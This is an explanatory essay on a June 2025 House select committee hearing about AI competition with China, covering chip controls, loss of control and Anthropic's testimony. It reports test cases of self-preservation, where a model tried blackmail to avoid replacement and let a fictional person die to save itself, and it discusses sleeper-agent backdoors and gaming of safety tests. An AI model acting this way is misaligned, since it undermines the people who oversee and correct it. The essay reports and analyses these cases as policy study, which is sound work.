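# The June 2025 House China Committee Hearing on AI: Superintelligence, Loss of Control and Competition with China

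## The committee, the hearing and its terms

On 25 June 2025 a select committee of the United States House of Representatives held a hearing on artificial intelligence (AI) titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The House sets up select committees for particular subjects, and this one covers America's strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The three witnesses were a defence strategist, a former Pentagon official who now works for an AI advocacy group, and a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. According to the official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), the session ran from 9:11 to 10:51 a.m. in a room of the Capitol Visitor Center. Sixteen members attended, eight from each party, and fourteen asked questions.

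A week before the hearing, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party announced in *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025) that it would examine how America could "outpace authoritarian regimes like the CCP" in AI. The announcement did not mention humans losing control of AI, but four of the fourteen questioners, two Democrats and two Republicans, raised the subject. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois played a clip from *The Matrix* and described its "rogue AI army". Neal Dunn of Florida asked whether he should worry about a test in which an Anthropic model had tried blackmail to avoid replacement. Nathaniel Moran of Texas asked about AI systems that do their own research, and Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked about governments, including the American one, losing control of their own systems. Jack Clark of Anthropic said he believed that "powerful AI" could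 be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027.

These exchanges took up a small part of the hundred-minute hearing. Chips, electricity, jobs and state law filled most of the rest, and the Fox Business article *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* described the hearing as a debate about how much the country could prioritize safety in the AI race. The hearing still matters to people who study catastrophic risk because, in these exchanges, members of both parties publicly took loss of control seriously in a forum devoted to China.

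### What the committee can and cannot do

Republicans created the committee when they took control of the House in 2023, according to the American Institute of Physics's *House Select Committee on the Strategic Competition*. Under the founding resolution, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 11* (2023), the committee's "sole authority" is to investigate and submit policy recommendations, and it has "no authority to take legislative action on any bill or resolution". Unlike a standing committee, it cannot take up a bill, amend it or send it to the full House. If it adopts a legislative proposal, it has 30 days to give the text to the standing committee responsible.

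In other respects, the committee resembles a standing committee. It can hold public hearings and issue subpoenas for testimony and documents, according to *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*, a guide from Congress's research service (Hudiburg, 2025). The Speaker may appoint up to 24 members, eleven of them in consultation with the minority leader.

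The House renewed the committee on 3 January 2025 and changed its remit. Its earlier task was to study the CCP's economic, technological and security progress. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 5* (2025), it now makes recommendations on countering the party's "economic, technological, security, and ideological threats", with all reports due by 31 December 2026. That wording does not obviously cover dangers that AI poses regardless of who builds it.

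John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chaired the hearing; the Speaker of the House (2025) had confirmed in February that he would stay on. Krishnamoorthi was the ranking member, or senior Democrat. Ro Khanna of California, who asked the last questions of the morning, took over that post in January 2026, according to a copy of the committee's Wikipedia entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, *United States House Select Committee on Strategic Competition*. Both leaders used their opening statements to promote bills. Moolenaar had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced AI chips. That day, the two men were introducing the No Adversarial AI Act, which would bar federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models. Krishnamoorthi was also drafting an AGI Safety Act. They sponsored these bills as individual members, and other committees would decide what became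 of them.

The format left little time for debate. A witness normally speaks for five minutes and each member then has five minutes for questions, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Rules of the Select Committee*. Members have a week to send further written questions, called questions for the record. Tokuda ran out of time and asked all three witnesses to answer in writing her question about loss of control. In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) replied on 10 September to two other Democrats, Seth Moulton and Haley Stevens, but the document contains no reply to Tokuda.

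### The witnesses

Thomas Mahnken is president of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research institute that works on defence strategy and spending. The center's profile of him, *Thomas G. Mahnken*, describes a career spent largely on military planning. He was deputy assistant secretary of defense for policy planning from 2006 to 2009, served on two congressional commissions on national defence strategy, spent 24 years as a Navy Reserve officer, and has published books on arms races and military innovation. He told Moolenaar that his first job in defence was on export controls. The center lists four areas of expertise for him, including China and future warfare but not AI.

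Mark Beall was the first director of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was then the Pentagon's office for bringing AI into military use, according to the Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Mark Beall*. Before that he had advised the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on great-power competition, according to ACT-IAC's *Mark Beall*. He later co-founded Gladstone AI, a company concerned with the security of the most advanced models, and co-authored a report for the State Department on the risks of such models. At the time of the hearing he was president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network. He directed the group's dealings with Congress and the executive branch, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mark Beall, Jr*, so persuading lawmakers was part of his job.

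Clark began as a technology journalist. According to his website, he wrote for publications including *Bloomberg BusinessWeek* and *The Register*, then was policy director of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, before helping to found Anthropic. He also writes *Import AI*, a weekly newsletter on AI research, and sat on the federal government's AI advisory committee until 2024. In June 2025 he was Anthropic's head of policy. *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, from AI for Good, gives his later title as head of public benefit.

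Jack Clark of Anthropic was the only witness whose company builds AI. In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) reported that all 18 US intelligence agencies had deployed Anthropic's government models. He asked for faster federal purchasing of AI and tighter limits on the chips available to Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Both requests would help Anthropic financially, though they may also be sound policy.

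### Washington in June 2025

Four current issues shaped the questions. The first was DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had startled the American AI industry in January. The committee had investigated the company earlier in the year. Moolenaar told the hearing that DeepSeek had "distilled" American models, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Krishnamoorthi added that it had used chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, and that it was sending Americans' data "straight into the hands of the CCP". To support the last charge, he showed DeepSeek's privacy policy, under which the company stores the data it collects on servers in China.

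The second was smuggling. Citing a recent report by the Center for a New American Security and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Beall said smugglers had moved an estimated 100,000 advanced AI chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in a single year. In his September answers, Clark pointed to a $390 million scheme in Singapore to pass servers to DeepSeek.

The Trump administration had just repealed the AI diffusion rule. The rule, issued in President Biden's last days in office, would have sorted countries into tiers and capped how many advanced chips most of them could buy. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, welcomed the repeal as a return to a "more strategic protective posture". The repeal left open how Washington would keep chips sold to third countries from ending up in China, and Moolenaar raised a version of this problem with Clark.

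The most urgent matter was a moratorium, then under debate in Congress, that would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for a period of years. Moulton reminded his colleagues that a vote on the bill was coming "at the end of the week", and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked each witness about the moratorium. Competition with China came up immediately because supporters of the moratorium argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies down.

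### What the terms mean

Speakers used several terms for future AI and did not always mean the same thing by them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks. At the hearing, Krishnamoorthi added the condition that the system "can take action without human intervention". Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Beall, whose testimony centred on ASI, suggested that such a system would be to people as people are to snails. He called it a theoretical technology that might arrive within several years.

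Clark used neither term. Anthropic speaks of "powerful AI", which it likens to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning many expert-level minds working at once on a company's computers. Beyond that image, Clark defined it only as "a major advancement beyond today's capabilities". He named no task or test score that would show it had arrived, which makes his forecast harder to check despite its precise dates. He also wasn't forecasting superintelligence. Neither he nor Beall told the committee that ASI would exist by early 2027, though someone who heard both could easily have come away with that impression.

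Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. It differs from misuse, where a person directs the system towards harm, for example to help make a biological weapon. Clark also spoke of "accident risks", a broader category by which he meant AI doing things its makers did not intend. The blackmail attempt that troubled Dunn is one example, but it took place in a test with a fictional company and invented emails, and the researchers remained in control throughout. Many people who worry about loss of control are most concerned about automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces their successors. If each generation designs the next, people may have less and less chance to catch a fault before it spreads. Beall told Moran that this was the "very clear red line in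 which the danger starts".

Export controls are US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and related technology abroad, in this debate chiefly to China. They matter so much because training and running the largest models takes enormous computing power, or "compute", and American firms design the best chips for it. Clark also wanted controls on some model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

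The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the government's AI testing office. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. CAISI tests models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with companies. Anthropic signed one in August 2024, and Clark said that his company "retains full autonomy over when and whether to release" its systems. Under that agreement, CAISI could tell the government that a model was dangerous but could not stop Anthropic from releasing it.

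### Three positions

Opinion did not divide neatly by party. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the country to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, while Dunn, a Republican, answered Clark's reassurances with "not sure I feel a lot better". The witnesses all favoured export controls and wanted America ahead of China, but they disagreed about what it would mean to fail.

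Mahnken (2025), in *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, treated AI as one more field in a long rivalry between states. To him, failure meant China overtaking the United States, either because Americans slowed themselves down out of fear or because they let China take their innovations and data. Clark thought America could come first and still fail if it built powerful AI without making it safe. But he saw no conflict so far between safety and speed, and he expected American companies to manage both.

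Beall distinguished two races. He wanted the United States to win the commercial and military race outright, but he thought superintelligence could endanger everyone, whichever country built it. Beall (2025) wrote in his prepared statement that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived", a line he left out when he spoke. He was open to narrow talks with Beijing about this second race.

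## The case for putting the race first

Moolenaar opened the hearing by announcing a "new Cold War" with AI at its centre. He likened it to the space race, with "algorithms, compute, and data" in place of rockets, and said that leadership in AI might well determine the future balance of power. He said American innovation had helped defeat communism in the last Cold War, but that the victory "wasn't guaranteed". In the committee's transcript, no member of either party argued that the race did not matter.

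Members worried about what the CCP would do with a lead. Krishnamoorthi accused the head of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, of developing AI that could "trigger a Uyghur alarm" so that the authorities could arrest members of that mostly Muslim minority. He also showed a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun and asked his colleagues to imagine it firing at an American soldier. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican and former counterintelligence officer, said China had tested a system called AI Commander that could produce 10,000 battle plans in under a minute. He said it was the type of tool one would want for an invasion of Taiwan. He also warned that Zhipu, a Beijing AI company, meant to lock Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets before Western firms arrived, as he thought Huawei had tried to do in the United States. Moulton quoted an article he had written two years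 earlier, which said that if America fell short in AI weapons, "someone else will set the moral guardrails".

If these members were right, China gains whenever caution slows America, so delay is the greatest danger. Moran was convinced that American innovators would win if the country would "get out of the way and let them innovate".

### Mahnken's argument

Mahnken made the fullest case for this view, starting from uncertainty about AI. In his written testimony, he called it "difficult, if not impossible" to predict how AI would develop, when people would adopt it or what would follow, and he described this as a fundamental point. When Moulton asked which norms an international agreement on AI should contain, Mahnken replied that the world was "so far from that" because of the uncertainty, and that the best approach was for the United States to lead its allies towards a democratic model.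 He seems to have meant that a country should not fix rules for a technology it cannot foresee, but should stay in a position to shape the rules later. He did not address the possibility that an unpredictable technology may turn out to be dangerous in ways nobody predicted, which makes uncertainty a reason for caution too.

He then said that American innovation relies on free enterprise, with the government as a customer and, where necessary, a regulator, while China is a "fast follower" whose system works by "ingesting and improving the innovations of others". He cited a book by the scholar Tai Ming Cheung in a footnote to support this, but gave no examples. He also expected the two countries to use AI differently. In what he called a low-trust society, the CCP would use it to tighten its control, while American companies would use it to help individuals do more. These are broad generalizations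 about national character, and his description of America is rather flattering.

Mahnken drew his two ways to fail, excessive fear and carelessness, from this contrast. He accepted the remedies for both, less regulation for fear and more restriction for carelessness, so he was not arguing for leaving the industry alone. When Dunn asked what mistakes Congress might make, Mahnken named letting "the free market rule" before overregulation, and he recalled Lenin's remark about capitalists selling communists the noose. He also told Moran that the government had an important part to play in slowing China down.

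He wanted "a strong defense with a strong offense", by which he meant restricting data and technology while having the government create demand for AI in areas vital to security and the economy. Because he expected a long competition, he also wanted countermeasures against China's efforts to acquire American data, and he warned that an enemy would treat large data centres as targets. He said his greater worry, if he had one, was that Americans would get bogged down in everything that could go wrong, while he suspected that no similar conversation was taking place in Beijing.

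### A war begun by mistake

Mahnken warned that Chinese commanders may trust AI too much. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, treats war as a science in which a commander can find the best solution. American officers, he said, tend to see it as an art and keep people at the centre of decisions. He told Dunn that Americans should worry about the Chinese letting "the algorithms do the deciding for them".

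He took this further when Nunn brought up Taiwan. He said the PLA was betting that AI would work out how to take the island, while the Americans were betting that it would help people make better-informed judgements. He worried mainly that the PLA's leaders would delude themselves about what AI could do, and that it would help them "not win a war but get into a war". This is also a good answer to the figure of 10,000 battle plans, since the number of plans doesn't show whether any of them would work.

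This danger is different from the others on his list because an American lead does not remove it. Even if the United States had better models, more chips and tighter controls, Chinese generals could still start a war on an AI system's wrong advice. Nunn replied that the United States faced the same challenge and also had to be "clear-eyed" about what it expected of AI. Mahnken relied on American military culture to keep people in charge. But he also wanted the government to push for faster adoption in national security, and he did not explain how that culture would hold up under the pressure.

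### The Manhattan Project comparison

Torres extended the argument from military advantage to superintelligence. He compared the contest with China to the race against Nazi Germany for the atomic bomb. He said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century, and that superpower "will set the rules for the rest of the world". He then asked Clark whether the Manhattan Project was the right comparison.

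Clark thought the comparison was partly wrong. Private companies had created frontier AI and were still building it, so the government would not be starting from the same place. He thought the comparison did hold for resources, because the original project had prioritized keeping what it needed inside the United States. He said AI needed energy and computing power at home because, as the technology became more sensitive, the country would want to develop the most powerful systems "under the full U.S. security umbrella".

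Torres moved straight on to electricity. He said China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with little more than 50 in the United States. He also attacked a bill before Congress that would all but repeal tax credits for clean energy. Clark estimated that the AI industry would need 50 gigawatts by 2027, but neither man mentioned whether anyone could control superintelligence.

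Congress had received a proposal for a new Manhattan Project seven months earlier. It came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to study how economic ties with China affect national security. The first recommendation in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners approved the report. They proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX rating" from the Secretary of Defense, which would require suppliers to fill AI orders first. Neither measure covered testing AI systems or keeping them under control.

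The USCC defined AGI as systems at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains", but added that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second part is close to what Torres called superintelligence, so the two proposals were closer than their terms suggest. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the USCC chapter behind the recommendation, argued for urgency because a lead in key technologies would "tip the balance of power". Its key findings on AI compared the two countries' chips, computing power, models and data, and put the United States ahead on the first three. None was about AGI, which leaves the report's boldest proposal with little visible support.

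In February 2025 Axios asked two commissioners how they had factored in the concern that humans could lose control of AGI. Michael Kuiken, who had put the idea to his colleagues, said that most people would rather see the American government have the capability. "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week," he said. He accepted that there were "definitely risks along the way" and said the country would have to confront them. Randall Schriver, then the vice chair, was not concerned about light regulation and would worry more if Americans were "complacent and asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

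Kuiken also had an answer to the objection Clark would raise in June. He told Axios that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme had both worked through contracts with industry, and that an AGI project could do the same. That weakens Clark's point, because the commissioners wanted to pay AI companies, not replace them. Kuiken's argument for hurrying is harder to assess. He said the United States should assume that China could surprise it at any time, rather than wait for intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than expected. This is prudent up to a point, but if even a lack of evidence for a Chinese lead is a reason to speed up, nothing the agencies found could ever justify slowing down.

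The USCC's later proposals were more modest. In 2025 it urged a national effort on quantum technology, arguing that "whoever leads in quantum (and artificial intelligence)" would control the encryption of the digital economy, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). Schriver was chair and Kuiken vice chair by the time of the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). The AI proposals described in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) were defensive. One would require independent security assessments before Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, could be used in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings. Another would make exporters of advanced AI chips to China prove that their sales did not use up manufacturing capacity that America needs. The article mentioned no AGI programme. Members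 of both parties still supported keeping America's AI lead at a hearing in June 2026, according to Quaggin's *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (2026).

### Would a lead last?

Mahnken's argument contains a tension. If China advances by absorbing American innovations, then faster American progress also speeds up China's, because every American advance gives China something new to absorb.

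When Moolenaar asked what the last Cold War taught about controlling technology, Mahnken said that export controls had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons because they covered "a very well-defined set of technologies" and few people had the know-how. Even so, North Korea and Iran had reached the nuclear threshold or passed it. AI is much harder to control, because thousands of people know how to build it and companies publish some models for anyone to download. Mahnken said export controls would not be sufficient, because over time the Chinese "are going to get better".

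Later evidence supports Mahnken's description of China but also strengthens the objection. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, partly because they performed nearly as well as the best models. It also found that much of China's apparent progress relied on capabilities extracted from American models. This is the fast following Mahnken described, and it happened while America was ahead.

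A lead in one part of AI may not bring a lead in the others. The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) says that even successful controls on training chips may not stop China from gaining an advantage in industry, because Chinese manufacturers can use open models and collect data that nobody else has. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers are racing along "other axes of progress", partly because of the constraints on their industry.

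The best reply is that America only has to stay ahead. Beall told LaHood that the two countries' relative speed is what matters, so the United States can accelerate, slow China down and "maintain that delta". A follower that depends on the leader's work will also find it hard to overtake. This is a good answer for military and commercial rivalry, where an advantage of even a few months is worth having if the country keeps renewing it. That is why Mahnken put so much weight on sustaining the lead.

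It is a weaker defence of Torres's claim that the first country to reach ASI would set the rules for everyone. For that to happen, the winner must turn a temporary lead into lasting power before the follower catches up. The Manhattan Project is awkward evidence that a winner can do this, because the United States got the bomb first and then faced decades of rivalry whose outcome, as Moolenaar said, was not guaranteed.

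The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) wrote in its study *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that being first to AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, at a lower cost than the alternatives, and it might fail. CNAS also advised Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China got there first, and China could presumably do the same to America. The study was about AGI, though, not the superintelligence Torres was talking about.

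His claim might still hold if AI research were automated. A lead of a few months could widen if each new system helped to build the next one faster than a rival could copy it. Nobody at the hearing made this argument explicitly, but Moran came closest when he asked how the United States could harness automated research while keeping the same capability from China. However, Beall drew his red line at automated research, so the best argument that a small lead could be decisive relies on the development he thought most dangerous.

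### Would being first help?

Kuiken's preference for American democracy makes sense as long as somebody is in charge of the system. If people have lost control of it, the nationality of its builders matters much less. Tokuda asked the witnesses whether a loss of control by any state, "including our own", could create an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to contend with. Clark told Moran that nobody would want an AI to design its own successor if it occasionally tries blackmail, and that without work on that problem "you will lose the race". So a person could accept everything Moolenaar and Mahnken said about China and still conclude that moving as fast as possible would not win the race.

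Those who put the race first can reply that American restraint would not remove the danger. If China is going to build these systems anyway, holding back only changes who builds them first. They can also argue that a comfortable lead gives a country time to stop and fix a fault, whereas a country that is level with its rival, or behind, will be tempted to press on.

This is a serious argument, but it works only if China would go ahead whatever America did and if the leading country is willing to spend some of its lead on safety. The race-first case is weakest on the second condition. Mahnken counted slowing down out of fear as one of the two ways to lose, and he agreed with Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, that too much emphasis on safety could slow progress. The commissioners called for a race to AGI without requiring systems to pass any test before the race continued. None of them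 described a warning sign that should make the United States use some of its lead for safety, and a country that never does so gets no safety benefit from being ahead.

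## The case that America can win and keep AI safe

Clark added a condition that was missing from the race-first argument. He told the committee that America could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning was "a necessary, but not sufficient, achievement" because the country also had to get safety right.

He wanted America to win for a political reason. He said AI systems reflect the societies that build them, so AI from an authoritarian state would carry authoritarian values whatever its engineers wanted. That argument has no bearing on whether anyone can control the system. On safety, he argued instead that AI is "a proliferation problem as much as one of great power competition". Dangerous abilities can spread to people no government directs, and an AI system can do harm nobody intended.

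### Misuse and accidents

Clark said the risk of misuse comes with progress, because a model that improves at science also improves at the dangerous parts of science, much as a good biologist could make a biological weapon. He said Anthropic had found that careful testing and controls could reduce this risk, while DeepSeek's models carried the same risk without the controls. His example of an accident was the blackmail test. He said nobody had yet seen such behaviour in the real world, but models from every major AI lab did similar things when tested. He concluded that "we can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China."

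This claim is reasonable for misuse, because a company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and outsiders can test whether it does. The claim is much weaker for accidents. If models from every major lab behaved as Clark's own evidence suggested, the American labs had not managed the problem either. They had found it, which has some value, but Clark described no remedy. He later made a narrower claim to Dunn, that Americans would learn of such behaviour in American models but not in Chinese ones. So the American advantage he described was mostly the ability to see the problem, and it would last only as long as companies kept looking and publishing what they found.

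An addendum to Clark's written testimony cited Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger sets off hidden behaviour, as a sign that some risks are hard to test for. This, he wrote, "underscores a need for trust in AI model developers". One could equally conclude that if tests can miss a serious fault, outsiders have more reason to check how a developer works and less reason to take its word.

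### What his three requests would do

Clark asked for tighter controls on chips, more federal testing and faster adoption of AI by government. Chip controls would help prevent misuse by slowing the development of Chinese models that lack safeguards, but they would not affect models that Chinese companies had already released, or stop a criminal from misusing an American one. They would also mean fewer powerful systems in places where Americans cannot see what goes wrong. They would not correct a fault in an American system, though they might give its developers more time to do so.

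Federal testing was the only request aimed directly at accidents in American models. Clark wanted CAISI to test for national security risks and also for "further afield ones, like the blackmail example". The second kind of test would have been largely new work. Clark told Khanna that the voluntary agreements then covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and some forms of cyberattack. He also proposed no consequence for a bad result. The case for federal testing was stronger for misuse, because the government knows things about weapons that companies do not. In his September answers, Clark admitted that Anthropic's expertise in national security was "limited relative to the federal government".

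He argued that agencies using AI would respond faster to threats and better understand how an adversary might use similar systems. These benefits mainly help defend against misuse. Government use of AI could either reduce or increase the risk from accidents. Officials who work with a model every day may notice when it behaves oddly, but they would also be putting it on classified networks, where an unintended action could do more damage.

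Two details of this request fit poorly with the rest of Clark's case. He listed fewer refusals when handling classified material as an advantage of Anthropic's government models. Analysts may well need that, but it loosens a safeguard. He also wanted federal security reviewers to approve whole "model families", so that agencies would not have to wait months to use each new version. The delays are a real problem, and the reviews cover computer security rather than how a model behaves. But a new version can behave differently from the last one, and Clark was asking to remove one of the few points at which the government had to approve it.

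### The September answers

In September Clark asked Congress to authorize CAISI permanently, which would make it harder for a later administration to close or redirect the office. He wanted CAISI to hire people who understood both national security and AI, and to get more access to classified computing so that it could examine powerful models without exposing its methods. Keeping those methods secret was part of his answer to Stevens, who had asked how to stop companies from gaming the tests.

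Clark was also "very concerned" that the administration had decided to license Nvidia's H20 chip for sale to China. The H20 has fast memory, which matters most when a trained model is answering questions or reasoning at length. Citing the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, he said the H20 was 20 percent better at this work than the H100, a chip the United States did not allow China to buy. Chinese firms had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s in the first quarter of 2025. He warned that large-scale sales would help China during 2026 and 2027, when Anthropic expected very powerful AI to emerge. He also supported a budget of $303 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls.

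Clark was less forthcoming on other points. Moulton asked which international norms on military AI should be non-negotiable, and Clark said people should stay involved in high-risk decisions and described Anthropic's usage policy. When Moulton asked how America could establish such norms, Clark repeated his three requests from June. Stevens asked whether Congress should consider licensing open-source models that raise security risks, and Clark replied that the government should be able to test them. Apart from his remarks on human oversight, his answers did not address AI acting against its makers' intentions. Moulton and Stevens had not asked about that, but Tokuda had raised it at the hearing, and it had been half of Clark's own argument in June.

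### Dunn asks whether to worry

Dunn had read about the blackmail test in Clark's newsletter. According to the transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, he was disturbed that the model had made no apparent effort to verify the damaging information, saying "It just used it." He said he was no expert but was concerned by the idea that his computer could turn on him and use his banking data, and he asked, "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?"

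Clark told him he shouldn't be, because AI companies "do this safety research and publish it openly", increasingly in partnership with CAISI. He suggested that Congress consider how to keep American companies publishing such work and how to study Chinese models for the same behaviour.

This explains how Dunn would find out about a problem, but not why he shouldn't worry about it. A company can publish an alarming result without knowing how to fix the problem. Clark's suggestion about keeping companies publishing also implies that they might stop.

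Dunn asked whether a Chinese system could act one way for six months and another way afterwards. Clark said it could, because Anthropic's research had shown that someone could plant such behaviour, and one of the company's teams would need about a month to check a single model for it. He presented this as a danger of Chinese models, and a developer does at least know how it trained its own. But his answer also meant that a model could seem safe when it wasn't. Dunn, who had asked for reassurance, thanked Clark and said he was not sure he felt a lot better.

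### Khanna asks about mandatory checks

Near the end of the hearing, Khanna pointed out that testing by CAISI was voluntary and asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require a minimum of outside verification. He kept the proposal mild, suggesting that the outsider might only verify "the company's own standards".

Clark said the question illustrated the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible". This was in tension with his earlier statement to Johnson that Anthropic had so far seen no trade-off between the two. He said the country had to decide what to test for and agree on the tests before it could consider whether voluntary testing was enough, and added, "My sense is it is too early."

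Khanna pressed Clark on who would design the tests and by when. Clark said companies, CAISI and the defence and intelligence agencies should design them together, ideally within a year, so that national security tests would exist before powerful AI did.

By his own dates, the tests would be ready around June 2026 and powerful AI might be possible by the end of that year. If Congress waited for the tests before it considered making them compulsory, it would have perhaps six months to write and pass a law. Clark had told Moulton it was hard to emphasize "how short the timeline is to act". Khanna's mildest version also didn't depend on agreed federal tests, because an auditor can check whether a company has followed its own published safety policy before the government decides what a good policy contains.

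### Did Clark hold back?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was exasperated by this exchange. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, published the week after the hearing, he wrote that Clark should have answered "yes", and that Congress could start moving towards mandatory checks without knowing the final requirements. He also thought the reply to Dunn did not explain why Dunn shouldn't worry.

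More broadly, Mowshowitz wrote that "Anthropic knows it is worse than you know, and hides this information" because it thinks this is good strategy. He credited Clark with many helpful statements but said he kept holding back. On jobs, for example, Clark told Khanna that Congress should start by collecting data. Mowshowitz complained that Clark spoke as if Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not predicted that AI could automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

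There is good evidence that Clark played down the risks at the hearing, though "hides" is too strong, since Amodei's forecast was public, Anthropic had published the blackmail results, and Clark brought them up himself. When Krishnamoorthi asked whether a model in another Anthropic experiment had let a fictional person die to save itself, Clark talked about "edge-case scenarios" and agreed only after Krishnamoorthi said, "So the answer is yes". Better evidence came a year later in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on AI regulation in which Amodei recalled that in 2023 and 2024 it was already clear to Anthropic that AI might become capable of "autonomous misbehavior that in extreme cases could even threaten humanity itself". Clark said nothing so stark to the committee. He came closest when he called the blackmail test "emblematic" of a kind of risk that the other witnesses had touched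 on.

The best defence of Amodei is in the same essay. He wrote that AI looked like a fairly ordinary technology to people who considered only what it could do at the time, and that it was hard to persuade most policymakers to do anything but leave it alone. Anthropic and other safety advocates therefore asked for measures that would make it easier to see what was coming or to act later, such as transparency laws and chip controls. He admitted that these were not enough, but wrote that they "felt like all that was possible".

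His second argument was that an early law might impose pointless duties and miss the real dangers, because nobody yet knew exactly what form the risks would take. He said this had happened more than once with Anthropic's own voluntary safety rules. Under a fixed list of requirements, he wrote, 95 percent of the company's compliance effort could easily go to things that hardly mattered. It is much harder for Congress to rewrite a law than for a company to rewrite its own rules.

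The setting also helps Clark's case. The committee had called the hearing on why America must lead, and it might have stopped listening to a witness who sounded as if he wanted to slow down. Mowshowitz accepted that Clark faced a dilemma.

This defence works better for Clark's tone than for his answer to Khanna, in which he turned down an offer of more than Anthropic was asking for. Beall, sitting next to him, told the members that people might lose control of superintelligence, and nobody dismissed him. Moran, a Republican who wanted government out of innovators' way, said he "absolutely" agreed that automated research was a red line. The argument about bad rules also doesn't apply to Khanna's mildest proposal, because checking a company against its own standards would not write a fixed list of requirements into law.

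### Who stood to gain

Hinson noted that several important people at Anthropic had held influential roles in the Biden administration and at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that has paid for much research on AI risk. She asked how the company managed potential conflicts of interest and made sure that everybody was "on that same page" about competition with China. Clark described no procedure for handling conflicts, but replied that Anthropic had "a simple goal", to win the race and make technology that people could rely on, and that it employed people from many backgrounds.

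Mowshowitz took the question to imply that concern about AI's dangers is a conflict of interest, while lobbying for one's own market share is patriotic. That may be unfair to Hinson, since a company's links to a funder and a past administration are legitimate to ask about. But no member asked Clark how Anthropic would profit from the policies he proposed.

Anthropic stood to profit from all of these policies. Chip controls would hold back Chinese competitors and might leave more chips for American buyers. Clark said every leading AI company kept needing more than it had planned for. Testing had commercial value too. Clark told Nunn that American safety standards, developed with the government, would help the industry sell abroad. When Moran asked him for the one thing America most needed to do to win, Clark named electricity first, computing power second, and government capacity to set standards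 and assure safety third.

His proposals for government adoption were close to a sales plan, since Anthropic was one of the few companies that could supply AI on the scale he proposed. He wanted agencies to buy directly from AI companies, without intermediaries that add four to 24 months, and to have separate budgets for AI subscriptions. He also proposed that the government find every task in which a federal employee processes text, images, audio or video and add AI to it. He wrote that this would effectively give every government worker an AI-powered assistant.

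Anthropic's commercial interest in these proposals does not make them wrong. Mahnken and Beall, whose organizations do not sell AI models, also supported chip controls and faster military adoption, and Beall wanted a classified programme to test for loss of control. The details on procurement had no such independent support at the hearing, so they deserve more suspicion. But Clark's three requests are not evidence of Anthropic's commitment to safety, because they served its commercial interest and none would have burdened the company much. He told LaHood that a federal framework could include transparency requirements, but American labs were already publishing safety policies. Khanna's idea, by contrast, would have imposed a new duty on Anthropic. Clark's refusal may have reflected a wish to protect the company's freedom or a sincere fear of a clumsy law, and we cannot tell which from the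 exchange alone.

### From "too early" to mandatory testing

Anthropic changed its position within a year. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Amodei said existing transparency laws were not enough and called for "more serious and binding regulation". His essay proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a certain level of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes the company's legislative framework, added that developers should publish regular reports on their overall risk.

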